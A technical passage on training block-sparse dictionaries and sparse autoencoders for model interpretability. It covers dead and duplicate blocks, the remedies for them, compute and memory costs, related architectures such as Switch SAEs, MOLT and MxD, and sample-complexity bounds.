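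Blocks with low overlap can still split a feature, because each can hold a different part of it. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found eight blocks that respond to month names, two of which account for 67% of the total code norm on those tokens. A flat SAE of the same layer had 77 latents that respond to month names, and the 12 dominant ones accounted for 28% of the activation. The blocks concentrated the feature far more than the flat SAE did, but the feature was still split across several of them.

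A collapsed block fires normally but has an effective rank well below b. The low rank is harmless if the feature has only one dimension, but it points to a failure if other blocks firing on the same tokens represent the feature's remaining dimensions.

| Failure | What the logs show | Harmless cases that look the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead block | firing rate near zero over a long window | a block for a rare feature |
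| Duplicate blocks | small principal angles between blocks | distinct features that share some directions |
| Collapsed block | effective rank near 1 although b is larger | a block for a one-dimensional feature |

### Dead latents in flat autoencoders

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) introduced an auxiliary loss, AuxK, for latents that never fire and so get no gradient. It picks the dead latents with the largest responses to the activation $x$ and trains them to reconstruct the residual $r = x - \hat x$ left by the active latents. Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents.

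Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same architecture, dictionary size and sparsity on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Dead rates ranged from under 5% to over 95%. On every language model they tested, at least one SAE had no dead latents. On many protein and vision models, most latents died even in the best configuration, and AuxK did not bring the dead rate below 75% in the worst cases.

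Simon and colleagues trace the difference to a few activation coordinates in some layers that have a large and nearly constant value on every token. These coordinates affect which latents fire even before training starts. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that coordinate is +0.01 receives +10 on every token, and a latent with −0.01 receives −10. The other coordinates contribute too little to cancel either offset, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

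They measure the severity of these outliers by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For a randomly initialised TopK SAE with n latents, the expected share of dead latents is approximately

$$\Phi\!\Big(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\Big), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. With 64 of 8,192 latents active and $\gamma = 15$, the formula gives 98%. AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with $\gamma$ near 15, had 98% dead latents at initialisation. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ and the dead rate had a rank correlation of 0.89. The formula predicts too many deaths when activations have heavy tails, because a rare extreme token can still make a latent fire.

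Training revives latents whose responses are positive but never rank among the k largest. This happens within about 200,000 steps, as the winning latents' responses shrink. The rectifier zeroes latents whose responses are always negative, so these can revive only if the SAE's bias, the offset it subtracts from every activation, moves towards the mean. The bias moves slowly. In synthetic runs with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead. AuxK cannot revive these latents because it applies the same rectifier. At moderate $\gamma$, it helps by keeping other latents' responses from falling below zero during training.

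Starting the bias at the centre of the activations can keep latents from dying. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, while centring kept the share near zero throughout training. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

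With centring alone, 58% of latents for the genomic model Evo1 stayed dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and few latents point along them. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, eliminated this kind of dead latent.

Attention layers in ordinary language models have a milder version of the same low-rank problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, found that about 60% of the directions account for 99% of the variance in attention outputs, while the residual stream (the running sum of all layers' outputs) needs over 90% of its directions to reach the same share. Among the published SAEs they examined, those trained on activations with fewer effective dimensions had more dead latents. Their remedy, active subspace initialization, draws the starting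 decoder directions from the span of the leading principal directions and copies them into the encoder.

At one million latents on Llama-3.1-8B attention outputs, this initialisation together with a different optimiser reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. The optimiser matters because ordinary Adam uses a running average of old gradients, so it keeps changing a latent's weights after the latent stops firing. SparseAdam updates only weights with a current gradient. The largest dictionaries trained with the initialisation alone had more dead latents than those trained with AuxK but reconstructed better, which suggests that many latents revived by AuxK contribute little to reconstruction. Wang and colleagues report limited gains on the residual stream, where most block dictionaries for language models have been trained, and say that the causal link between low rank and dead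 latents is still unclear.

### Block versions of these remedies

Block versions of AuxK and the transposed encoder are in use. Fel and colleagues train the s blocks that rank just below the active ones to reconstruct the residual, with a weight of 1/s. Because these blocks are chosen by rank, some may be alive, and some dead blocks may be left out. With s = 32, a block that ranks 65th or lower on every token gets no gradient from either the main loss or the auxiliary loss.

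The runner-up loss may also discourage duplicates. If a runner-up has the same subspace as an active block, it reproduces a contribution already removed from the residual, so the loss pushes it away from that subspace. The effect is probably small at a weight of 1/s, and Fel and colleagues do not present the loss as a remedy for duplicates.

The vanilla featurizer's encoder is initialised as the transpose of its decoder and scaled so that block norms start at the right size. According to the implementation notes, this removes most dead blocks without an auxiliary loss, but the notes give no death rate. The Grassmannian featurizer's encoder is tied to its decoder, so the two stay matched throughout training.

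SASA's auxiliary loss selects coordinates individually. Because the gate switches whole blocks, the inactive coordinates are in practice those of dead blocks. On each token, the loss trains 384 of them on GPT-2, or 256 on Mistral-7B, to reconstruct the residual, with the same weight as the main reconstruction error. The 384 coordinates could make up 64 complete blocks of six, but they could also come from 384 different blocks. The loss would then train one column of each block and leave the other five near their starting values, so a revived block may start out collapsed. Ranking dead blocks by norm and training all their columns would avoid this.

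Simon and colleagues tested their remedies on flat SAEs, and Wang and colleagues tested theirs on flat SAEs and on Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. Their arguments can still be extended to blocks by calculation. A block responds to an activation with $E_g\mu + E_g(x-\mu)$, and the first term is the same on every token. The gate selects the blocks where this term has the largest norm almost every time. Signed codes remove the slow kind of death, since there is no rectifier to hold a block at zero, but blocks still compete for selection.

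For a random encoder, the constant term has length $\gamma\chi$, where $\chi$ is the length of a vector of b standard normal numbers and the unit is the typical variation along one direction. When $\gamma$ is large, a block can win on some token only if

$$\gamma\chi + C > \gamma q,$$

where q is the value of $\chi$ that only s of the G blocks exceed. For 20 active blocks out of 4,096 with b = 6, q is about 4.3, while half of all blocks have $\chi$ below 2.3. The resulting estimates, beside the flat formula for the same number of columns, are:

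| Outlier severity $\gamma$ | Dead latents, 120 active of 24,576 | Dead blocks of six, 20 active of 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 88% | 79% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% |

These are rough estimates for the moment before training. During training, blocks should recover faster than latents, because all of their deaths are the kind that become less common as the winners shrink. GPT-2 has $\gamma$ below 1 and should be safe. Vision models are at greater risk, since Simon and colleagues count DINOv3 among the models with the most dead latents. The Grassmannian code printed by Fel and colleagues has no offset, so anyone using it should subtract the mean first.

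Active subspace initialization can also be applied to blocks by starting each one as b random orthonormal directions inside the leading principal subspace. The blocks then overlap more at the start, because the same number of them must fit in fewer dimensions.

### Copies inside a group

Collapse and duplication both appeared in an early attempt to train groups on language models. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann (2025) describe about three months of experiments from the summer of 2024, after Engels's work on circular features. They kept the ordinary SAE design and replaced only the penalty, using the Group Lasso, which sums the norms of fixed groups of latents.

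Their synthetic data contained 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. Each circle lay in the plane of two random unit vectors, which made it slightly elliptical. Each was present with probability 1/100, so an activation was the sum of points from 16 circles on average. This problem is much harder than the later synthetic test by Fel and colleagues.

The first SAEs trained were flat, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents. Their decoder directions lay almost entirely inside the right planes, but they recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE used about twice as many latents per circle as the smaller, which is feature splitting.

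With groups of two, both latents in a group settled in the same plane, as intended, but they became copies of the same vector. Duplication lowers the penalty, which is the norm of the group's code. If one latent with a unit-length direction contributes a vector of length a, its code and the penalty are both a. Two identical latents can produce the same vector by each supplying a/2, and the penalty is then the norm of (a/2, a/2), or about 0.71a. With six copies it falls to about 0.41a.

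Engels and colleagues fixed the copies by adding a loss that penalises positive dot products between directions in a group, after which the two directions became perpendicular. The Grassmannian featurizer's orthonormal columns make copies impossible. The vanilla featurizer limits each block's Frobenius norm, which cancels the reduction in penalty from copying a direction, but under a Group Lasso penalty this limit would favour collapse onto fewer directions. Within the limit, a block can have one column of length 1 or two perpendicular columns of length 0.71, and the two-column block needs a code 1.41 times as long for the same contribution. This may be one reason why Group Lasso blocks concentrate on few directions.

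### Several groups for one circle

The other problem in the synthetic runs was that several groups shared each plane, much as latents had in the flat SAEs. Engels and colleagues never solved it. The rectifier is probably part of the cause, because it limits two perpendicular latents to a quarter of their plane. A circle then needs at least two groups of two latents, or four if each point may use only one group. Signed codes remove that requirement but not all duplication, since Jerpelea and Ananthram's signed blocks still split some features.

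A further experiment tested whether training could repair bad groups. Engels took a model trained on the synthetic data, shuffled its latents among the groups and resumed training. The model could not rearrange them into the correct groups.

The penalty favours the correct arrangement. For a point at a random angle on a circle of radius a, the penalty on two perpendicular latents is a if they share a group and 1.27a on average if they are in separate groups. But a group is a fixed set of positions in the dictionary, so a latent cannot move gradually from one group to another. Its direction would have to turn from one circle's plane to another's, and on the way it would represent neither circle well, so the loss would rise before it fell.

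Engels and colleagues trained group SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. At the same sparsity, they reconstructed the activations slightly better than a ReLU SAE, which was already an outdated baseline. The two latents in a group often fired on the same tokens, so the groups made sense semantically. The dictionary directions were less similar to their nearest neighbours, which could mean less splitting, but the dictionary also contained many duplicates. Some of the planes were interpretable, but Engels saw little striking multi-dimensional structure in them and thought clustering an ordinary SAE's latents would have found the same examples.

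They also looked for the calendar circles by examining reconstructions for sentences ending in a month name, using only the 25 most active latents of each SAE. Both SAEs' reconstructions had a circle in the third and fourth principal components. The flat latents mostly pointed at single months, while many grouped latents fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 grouped latents had their partner among the 25. Both designs needed many latents to span the plane for both weekdays and months, so grouping had only partly gathered each feature into a single group. Versions with a TopK gate or a separate gating step did not match the small gain in reconstruction. TopK did especially badly, and they did not investigate why.

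Dalili and Mahdavi later trained a fixed-count gate successfully on the same layer of the same model. Their dictionary differs from the earlier one in several ways, including its signed codes, blocks of six, selection by norm and auxiliary loss, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered.

### Learning the groups

A more basic problem with fixed groups is that features may need groups of different sizes, and one latent may belong in several. Engels and colleagues considered periodically reassigning latents according to how often they fire together, but never tried it. Another idea was to treat every run of consecutive latents as a group, so that groups could overlap, but Engels recalls that the results were not particularly promising.

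Engels spent more effort on a learned "group space", in which each latent has a position and nearby latents form a group. Before using it in an SAE, he tested it on 100 points. Training pulled points that appeared together to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed the others at least 1 apart. This worked when only one pair appeared at a time. When every pair appeared independently with probability 0.1, the true pairs still formed, but chance co-occurrence pulled on all the points and bent the arrangement into a ring. Real features also occur together, so the same pull would act in a real dictionary.

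Engels ends with doubts about the whole direction. There may be far more multi-dimensional structures than concepts. At a model's embedding layer, for example, a dictionary with one latent per vocabulary token reconstructs every embedding perfectly with one active latent, yet the embeddings probably contain many more shapes than tokens. Success is also hard to measure because a group of related latents may be one multi-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional ones, and researchers know the true answer for only a few circles. He also expects clustering and Matryoshka SAEs (flat SAEs trained so that the first part of the dictionary also works alone) to be strong competitors.

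Later work on block dictionaries partly addresses this. Synthetic tests now have known features, and SASA had lower absorption than Matryoshka SAEs in Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 comparison. It is still unclear whether a block found in a real model is one feature or several correlated ones.

### The best dictionary and the one training finds

Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem on oversized blocks is also relevant to splitting. With one feature, one active block and a nuclear-norm penalty of moderate weight $\lambda$, the loss is lowest only when a single block contains the whole feature.

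The penalty does the work in this result. If the feature's average variance along one of its directions is v, a block that covers this direction at its best scale has a combined error and penalty of

$$\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4v} \qquad \text{if } v > \lambda/2 .$$

With v = 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 0.44. If two blocks split the tokens evenly, each has a variance of 0.5 and a loss of 0.375, for a total of 0.75. The total is higher because each block needs its own copy of the map and the penalty applies to both copies. Without the penalty, two copies that each reconstruct their share perfectly have the same loss as one block, so training would not favor merging them.

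The guarantee depends on allowing only one active block. If two blocks may fire together, each can reproduce the feature at half its scale. Together they give the same reconstruction at the same penalty, because halving a map halves its nuclear norm. Two blocks that hold different dimensions of the feature would also match a single block on both. In a dictionary with 20 active blocks, the limit on active blocks is the main thing that discourages such arrangements. A second block on one feature takes a place that another feature could use, but this matters little on tokens with fewer than 20 features. This fits Jerpelea and Ananthram's finding that extra active blocks made splitting worse.

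Even when a single block is optimal, training may not reach it. Suppose blocks A and B each fit only their own half of a ring well. Merging them would require A to learn B's points, but the gate sends those points to B, so A receives no reconstruction gradient from them. Small changes to A's weights reassign only the few points near the boundary. The theorem identifies the lowest loss for one feature with unlimited data, but it doesn't show how training would reach that loss.

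### Checks and remedies, in order

The checks that take little compute come before training, because some failures are already present at initialisation. Steps 2 to 4 apply remedies with some published support, but the duplicate repairs in step 6 are proposals.

1. Collect a sample of activations and compute $\gamma$ and the principal components. Subtract the centre of the activations in any case, since this is almost free. Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median to the mean. If the effective rank is below about 2% of d, they recommend whitening as well. For attention outputs, start the blocks inside the leading principal subspace.

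2. Start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, scaled so that block norms have the right size. Use signed codes, and keep the columns within a block from aligning, either by making them orthonormal or by penalising their dot products. The penalty should cover negative dot products too, since opposite columns also collapse when codes are signed.

3. Log the firing rate of every block over a window long enough for the average block to fire at least a few hundred times. Look at both ends of the distribution. Many dead blocks together with a few that fire on every token suggest an uncentred mean.

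4. Add an auxiliary loss that selects whole dead blocks by norm. If blocks still die in a very wide dictionary, use an optimiser that leaves a block's weights alone when the block has no gradient. Judge the result by reconstruction as well as by the dead count, because revived blocks may contribute little.

5. Compute the effective rank of each block's contributions. For low-rank blocks, check whether other blocks fire on the same tokens with the feature's missing dimensions. If they do not, the features are probably one-dimensional, and a smaller b would save columns.

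6. Compare blocks by principal angles to find copies, and by firing correlation to find features that several blocks share. For clear copies, one could delete the less active block and restart it on the residual, much as some flat SAE methods reset dead latents. Reshuffling columns and training on is unlikely to help, judging by the shuffled groups.

7. Count how many blocks respond to a few known features, such as weekdays and months. If the count is high, try fewer active blocks or a larger b in a small run, since further training probably won't merge the pieces.

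## What training costs

The two largest uses of compute in training are running the big model to produce activations and multiplying every activation by every encoder column. Running the model takes most of the time for small dictionaries, while the encoder multiplication takes most of it for dictionaries with millions of columns. Repairing dead and duplicate blocks needs little compute compared with the encoder multiplication.

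### The work for one token

The table lists the multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) needed for SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary and for a flat TopK SAE. The dictionary has 4,096 blocks of six columns, with 20 blocks active. The SAE has the same 24,576 columns, with 120 active latents.

| Step | Operations per token | SASA on GPT-2 | Flat SAE, same columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
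| Multiply the activation by the encoder | G × b × d | 18,900,000 | 18,900,000 |
| Compute block norms, or apply the rectifier | G × b | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Find the largest scores | about G | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| Add up the active columns | s × b × d | 92,000 | 92,000 |

Encoding is over 99% of the work in both cases. Computing the norms takes 1/d as much work as encoding, and decoding takes s/G as much. With the same number of columns, a linear block dictionary therefore takes about as much work as a flat SAE, and it has fewer scores to rank. Ranking across a batch does not change the number of scores per token. For Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi ranked the 16.8 million norms of 4,096 tokens together, which is still 4,096 norms per token.

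Increasing the block size b adds encoding work if the number of blocks G stays fixed. With 4,096 blocks on GPT-2, going from b = 1 to b = 6 raises the work from 3.1 million to 18.9 million multiply-adds, because the dictionary has six times as many columns. If the designer reduces G to keep the number of columns constant, b does not affect the main term.

Training adds a backward pass. The reconstruction gradient reaches only the active blocks, so an efficient implementation needs three more products of size s × b × d. One carries the error back to the codes, and the other two give the gradients of the active decoder columns and encoder rows. A simpler implementation keeps the inactive codes as zeros and multiplies by the full matrices, which takes five full-size products per token instead of one. The choice of implementation therefore affects compute far more than the choice between blocks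 and single latents.

### A dictionary of a million blocks

Take d = 4,096, as in Mistral-7B, and 1,048,576 blocks of four. The dictionary has 4,194,304 columns, and its encoder has about 17.2 billion weights, more than twice as many as Mistral-7B itself. An untied decoder doubles this to 34.4 billion. Adam also stores two running averages for every weight, and a standard training loop stores a gradient. With four bytes per number, the memory adds up as follows (1 GiB is $2^{30}$ bytes):

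| Stored during training | Tied encoder | Untied encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 64 GiB | 128 GiB |
| Weights and Adam's averages | 192 GiB | 384 GiB |
| Weights, averages and gradients | 256 GiB | 512 GiB |

Dalili and Mahdavi trained each of their dictionaries on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The million-block dictionary would need at least four such GPUs if tied and at least seven if untied. The Grassmannian featurizer can be tied because its blocks are orthonormal. Tying halves the memory but leaves the encoding work unchanged.

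Gradients are the easiest part to shrink. With 20 active blocks per token and 4,096 tokens per batch, one step touches at most 81,920 blocks, under 8% of the dictionary. Storing gradients only for those blocks removes most of the difference between the last two rows. SparseAdam, which some flat SAE runs use to avoid dead latents, also skips the update for all the other blocks but still has to store their running averages.

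Each token also has 4.2 million codes before the gate, so the codes for a batch of 4,096 tokens take up another 64 GiB. The training code therefore has to encode the batch in smaller pieces and keep only the 80 active codes per token.

Splitting the dictionary across GPUs is fairly simple, as long as each block stays on one GPU. Each GPU can encode its own blocks and share its s largest block norms. One exchange then finds the s largest overall, and a second sums the partial reconstructions, with each GPU sending only d numbers per token. Flat SAEs can use the same scheme.

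### The price of constraints and penalties

Restoring orthonormal columns by QR decomposition takes about $2db^2$ multiply-adds per block, including forming the new columns. For the whole dictionary this is $2Gdb^2$, or 137 billion in the million-block example. Encoding one token takes $Gbd$, so a QR pass takes as much compute as encoding $2b$ tokens, or eight tokens when $b = 4$. Fel and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 activations and needed a QR pass only every 20 steps, which would spread that work over about 164,000 tokens. GPUs run many tiny factorisations less efficiently than one large multiplication, but even a hundredfold slowdown would add only about half a percent to encoding time.

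SASA's nuclear-norm penalty looks much more expensive. The map $D_gE_g$ of one GPT-2 block is a 768 × 768 matrix, and forming all 4,096 of them would take about 14 billion multiply-adds and 2.4 billion stored numbers. Dalili and Mahdavi compute the penalty through the identity

$$\|W_g\|_* = \operatorname{tr}\big((W_g^\top W_g)^{1/2}\big), \qquad W_g = D_gE_g ,$$

which needs only the eigenvalues of $W_g^\top W_g$. That matrix is also 768 × 768, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of

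$$(D_g^\top D_g)(E_gE_g^\top),$$

which is only b × b. Computing the two small factors takes $2db^2$ multiply-adds per block, the same as a QR pass. For blocks of six, the penalty therefore costs about twelve tokens' worth of encoding per step, and its gradient costs a similar amount. In a batch of 4,096 tokens the two together add about 0.6%. The square root needs some care, because its slope is infinite at zero and the penalty pushes eigenvalues towards zero. Adding a small constant under the root avoids this.

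Ranking blocks by the norm of their decoded output, which corrects for badly scaled columns, adds about $b^2$ multiply-adds per block for each token. That is a fraction $b/d$ of the multiply-adds used for encoding, or 0.8% for SASA on GPT-2.

### Regions and nonlinear units

A mixture of factor analyzers has to compare each activation with every region. Done directly, this would mean inverting a d × d covariance matrix for each region. The low-rank form of the covariance avoids it. For region j, write $r = x - \mu_j$, $h = W_j^\top\Psi^{-1}r$ and $M_j = I + W_j^\top\Psi^{-1}W_j$. Then

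$$r^\top C_j^{-1} r = r^\top\Psi^{-1}r - h^\top M_j^{-1}h ,$$

and $M_j$ is only R × R. The same quantities give the activation's coordinates inside the region, since Shafran and colleagues compute these as $M_j^{-1}h$. The work per token is about $(R+1)d + R^2$ multiply-adds per region. With R = 10 and d = 4,096, the $R^2$ term adds only 0.2%, so a region costs practically the same as a block with R + 1 columns. Recomputing every $M_j$ after a weight update costs another nine tokens' worth of encoding.

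Shafran and colleagues' largest mixtures for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,000 regions and so 352,000 columns. They need about 1.4 billion multiply-adds per token, eleven times as many as SASA's Mistral-7B dictionary. The centres, directions and noise determine the encoder, so it doesn't have to be stored separately. However, the backward pass has to include every unit, because none is exactly inactive. Shafran and colleagues chose R = 10 partly to keep training manageable. They initialise the centres with K-means clustering on 4 million activations, and one K-means pass takes less than half a percent of the work of computing the densities for their 100 million training activations.

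SMixAE's nonlinear encoders need more compute and memory than linear ones, because each unit maps the activation into a wider space of h dimensions before reducing it to a short code. Selection happens after the codes are computed, so every unit runs its full encoder on every token. The encoding work rises from $Gbd$ to roughly $Ghd$. If h were four times b, the encoder would need four times the compute and memory of a linear encoder with the same codes. A nonlinear decoder adds much less work, since only the selected units run it. A design could keep the curved surfaces and avoid most of the extra work by selecting units with a linear encoder and running nonlinear layers only for the selected ones.

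### Routing to a smaller dictionary

All the designs so far multiply each activation by the whole encoder. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Switch SAE, which avoids this by dividing a flat dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts. A small router multiplies the activation by an N × d matrix and picks the most probable expert, and only that expert encodes and decodes the token. This allows N times as many latents for the same work per token, or the same number of latents for about 1/N of the work.

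A block version would work the same way. Dividing the million-block dictionary into 128 experts would give each one 8,192 four-column blocks, or 32,768 columns, the size of SASA's whole Mistral-7B dictionary. Encoding a token would take about 134 million multiply-adds instead of 17.2 billion, and the router would add half a million. Memory use would not shrink, because all the experts would still have to be stored.

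Routing can duplicate features across experts. If the router sends legal contracts to one expert and chat messages to another, both need a weekday block. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Switch SAE's experts specialise little and repeat many of each other's features. Its alternative activates two or more experts per token and takes the largest latents across all of them. With e of N experts active, the work is e/N of the full product, so using two experts out of 128 would still reduce the work by a factor of 64. In a block dictionary, each repeated feature would use b columns instead of one.

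### Low-rank transforms in place of MLP layers

Two other designs reduce computation by giving each large unit a gate that depends on only one direction in its input. Both replace an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, and learn to predict the layer's output from its input, so they are not dictionaries for activations. The usual sparse replacement is a transcoder, which is built like a flat SAE but trained on this prediction task.

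Anthropic's sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) comes from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x ,$$

where $\phi$ is a simple activation function, the scalar $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ decides whether transform t is active and how strongly, and $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of low rank. Their best results came from mixed ranks between 32 and 512. A MOLT has N transforms of the highest rank, and the number of transforms doubles each time the rank halves, up to 16N at the lowest. That makes 31N transforms with a combined rank of 2,560N. The gate reads 31N directions, only about 0.6% of the weights, and the rest of the computation runs only for active transforms.

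Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) and transcoders with matching parameter counts on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They doubled the training steps each time they doubled the size, which quadrupled the compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features. The smallest MOLTs had lower error at every sparsity level than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. On a different, 18-layer model, MOLTs also responded to small changes in the input more like the original layer did. Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that poor tuning may explain why the transcoders stopped improving with scale.

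The comparison also counts one active transform as one active transcoder feature, although a rank-512 transform passes on 512 numbers and a feature passes on one. This probably accounts for some of the advantage. Comparing block dictionaries with flat SAEs at equal numbers of active units would have the same problem.

MOLT's mixed ranks beat uniform ranks at the same number of parameters, while the mixed block sizes of Jerpelea and Ananthram failed. A plausible reason is that a MOLT gate has its own direction, so a transform's rank doesn't inflate its score. A block dictionary could copy this gate and cut the encoding work by a factor of b. But a ring centred on the origin has points on both sides of any plane through the origin, so a rectified gate with a single direction would miss about half the ring. Such a gate could work for features whose points all share a large offset.

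*Mixture of Decoders* (MxD) makes every transform full-rank and saves parameters by sharing. In the design of Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, a dense hidden vector z, like the one in the original MLP, feeds N linear experts, and a TopK gate activates a few of them. The matrix of expert n is $D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$, where all experts share D and each has its own vector $c_n$. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, the expert has the same rank as D. The output simplifies to

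$$\Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) * (D^\top z) ,$$

where $a_n$ is the gate's value for expert n and * multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For GPT-2, with 21,490 experts and 3,072 hidden units, separate matrices would need 50.7 billion weights, while the shared form needs 18.9 million.

Oldfield and colleagues trained on 480 million tokens for each of four language models, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B. The replacement layer for Llama had 86,015 experts and 604 million parameters. Over 108 trained layers, MxDs preserved the models' next-token predictions better than transcoders at every sparsity level, and did about as well on tests of how interpretable and steerable the units were. Counts of active units need the same caution here, since each active expert can apply a full-rank map. Oldfield and colleagues list the gate's heavy computation as a limitation, and by the sizes above it accounts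 for nearly 80% of the multiply-adds in the GPT-2 layer.

Sharing factors in this way would restrict an activation dictionary much more. A four-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space has 16,368 degrees of freedom, and rescaling the coordinates of a shared basis provides at most 4,095, so the dictionary could not represent most subspaces. The results for MOLT and MxD are good evidence that large sparse units can be trained efficiently, but they do not show that a block dictionary could reconstruct activations at the same scale.

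### Producing the activations

Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing Mistral-7B activations for one million tokens took about 25 times as long as running SASA's forward and backward passes on them. An operation count roughly agrees. For each token, Mistral-7B needs roughly one multiply-add for each of its approximately seven billion weights, while SASA's encoder needs 134 million. The ratio of Mistral-7B's operations to SASA's is about 50 if the backward pass touches only active blocks, and about 11 if the implementation uses five full matrix products.

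The measured time covers a full pass through Mistral-7B, although the dictionary only needs the activation that enters layer 8. The model has 32 layers, so stopping there would skip about three quarters of the work and lower the ratio to about six. A full pass can also supply activations to dictionaries at many layers at once, which lowers the compute per dictionary.

The million-block dictionary has 128 times as many columns as SASA's Mistral-7B dictionary, which has 32,768. If training time grows in proportion to the number of columns, training the larger dictionary would take about five times as long as producing the activations with a full pass, and about 20 times as long with early stopping. Training and producing the activations would take equal time at about 820,000 columns with a full pass and 205,000 with early stopping.

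A larger language model takes a larger share of the work again. Its work per token grows with its number of weights, while the work of a dictionary with a fixed number of columns grows only with the activation width d. A model with 70 billion weights and d = 8,192 does about ten times as much work as Mistral-7B, and each dictionary column takes twice as much. The language model would then do about 120 times as much work as a dictionary with 32,768 columns, up from 25 times for Mistral-7B. At the million-block size, the two would do roughly equal work.

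Caching activations can further reduce compute when researchers train several dictionaries. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on stored DINOv3 activations, with three passes over the data for each. If all the runs read the same files, each activation was used 864 times. Storage limits how many activations can be cached. At two bytes per number, activations for the 500 million tokens in SASA's Mistral-7B run would take 4.1 TB.

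Bigger dictionaries also need more tokens. In SASA's Mistral-7B run, with ten of 4,096 blocks active, the average block fired about 1.2 million times over 500 million tokens. With 20 of a million blocks active, the average block would fire fewer than 10,000 times over the same data. Matching the earlier rate would take 64 billion tokens, whose activations would fill over 500 TB if cached. Encoding them would take about $10^{21}$ multiply-adds, or about 80 days on one A100 at its peak half-precision speed, before any backward pass. Real runs would probably not need to match the rate exactly, since Shafran and colleagues' largest mixtures averaged only about 3,100 activations per region. But if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the columns, the compute for producing activations grows linearly and the compute for training the dictionary grows with the square, so the encoder eventually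 takes up most of the compute.

### Whether subspaces need fewer samples

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that blocks could reduce the number of activations needed for training, as well as the work of interpretation. A flat SAE that splits a feature into N directions needs examples of every slice, while a block only needs enough examples to find one subspace.

They give a bound for each case. Suppose each example of the feature activates only the nearest of N fixed directions. For every direction to receive at least one example with probability $1-\delta$, the number of examples must satisfy

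$$n \;\ge\; (N-1)\log\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta} .$$

This resembles collecting a full set of cards, where the last few missing cards take the longest to find. The other bound concerns a subspace of dimension r, estimated from the principal directions of examples spread evenly over a sphere of radius t. Every point of the feature lies within $\varepsilon$ of the estimated subspace, with probability $1-\delta$, if

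$$n \;\ge\; 128\,r^2\log\!\Big(\frac{2d}{\delta}\Big)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The number of directions N grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{r-1}$, so for large r the flat SAE should need far more examples. The table quantifies this for an error of a tenth of the radius, d = 4,096 and a probability of 95%. The minimum N is the area of the sphere divided by the area that one direction can cover.

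| Feature dimension r | Directions, at least | Examples to reach them all, at least | Examples sufficient for the subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 86 | 610,000 |
| 4 | 2,300 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| 6 | 290,000 | 4.6 million | 5.5 million |
| 8 | 34 million | 690 million | 9.8 million |

Taken at face value, the bounds imply that subspaces need fewer examples at this accuracy only for features with more than six dimensions. They show no such advantage for a weekday ring or a typical DINOv3 feature, partly because the subspace bound is very loose. Its examples are noiseless and lie exactly in the subspace, so any r independent examples span it. Two examples are enough for a ring, while the flat dictionary needs at least 86.

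That advantage comes from the idealised setting, though. Real activations contain other features and noise, and training has to identify which tokens contain the feature. The flat bound also assumes one active direction per example, so it no longer applies once r directions may be active on the feature. A real flat SAE can also leave a larger error instead of covering every slice to within a tenth of the radius. Neither bound therefore predicts how many tokens a real run needs.

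Blocks also don't give each column more training signal on average. With the same number of columns and active coefficients, the average column is active on the same share of tokens in a block-sparse dictionary as in an ordinary sparse one. Any reduction in training compute would have to come from using those updates better, for example by not learning the same feature many times.

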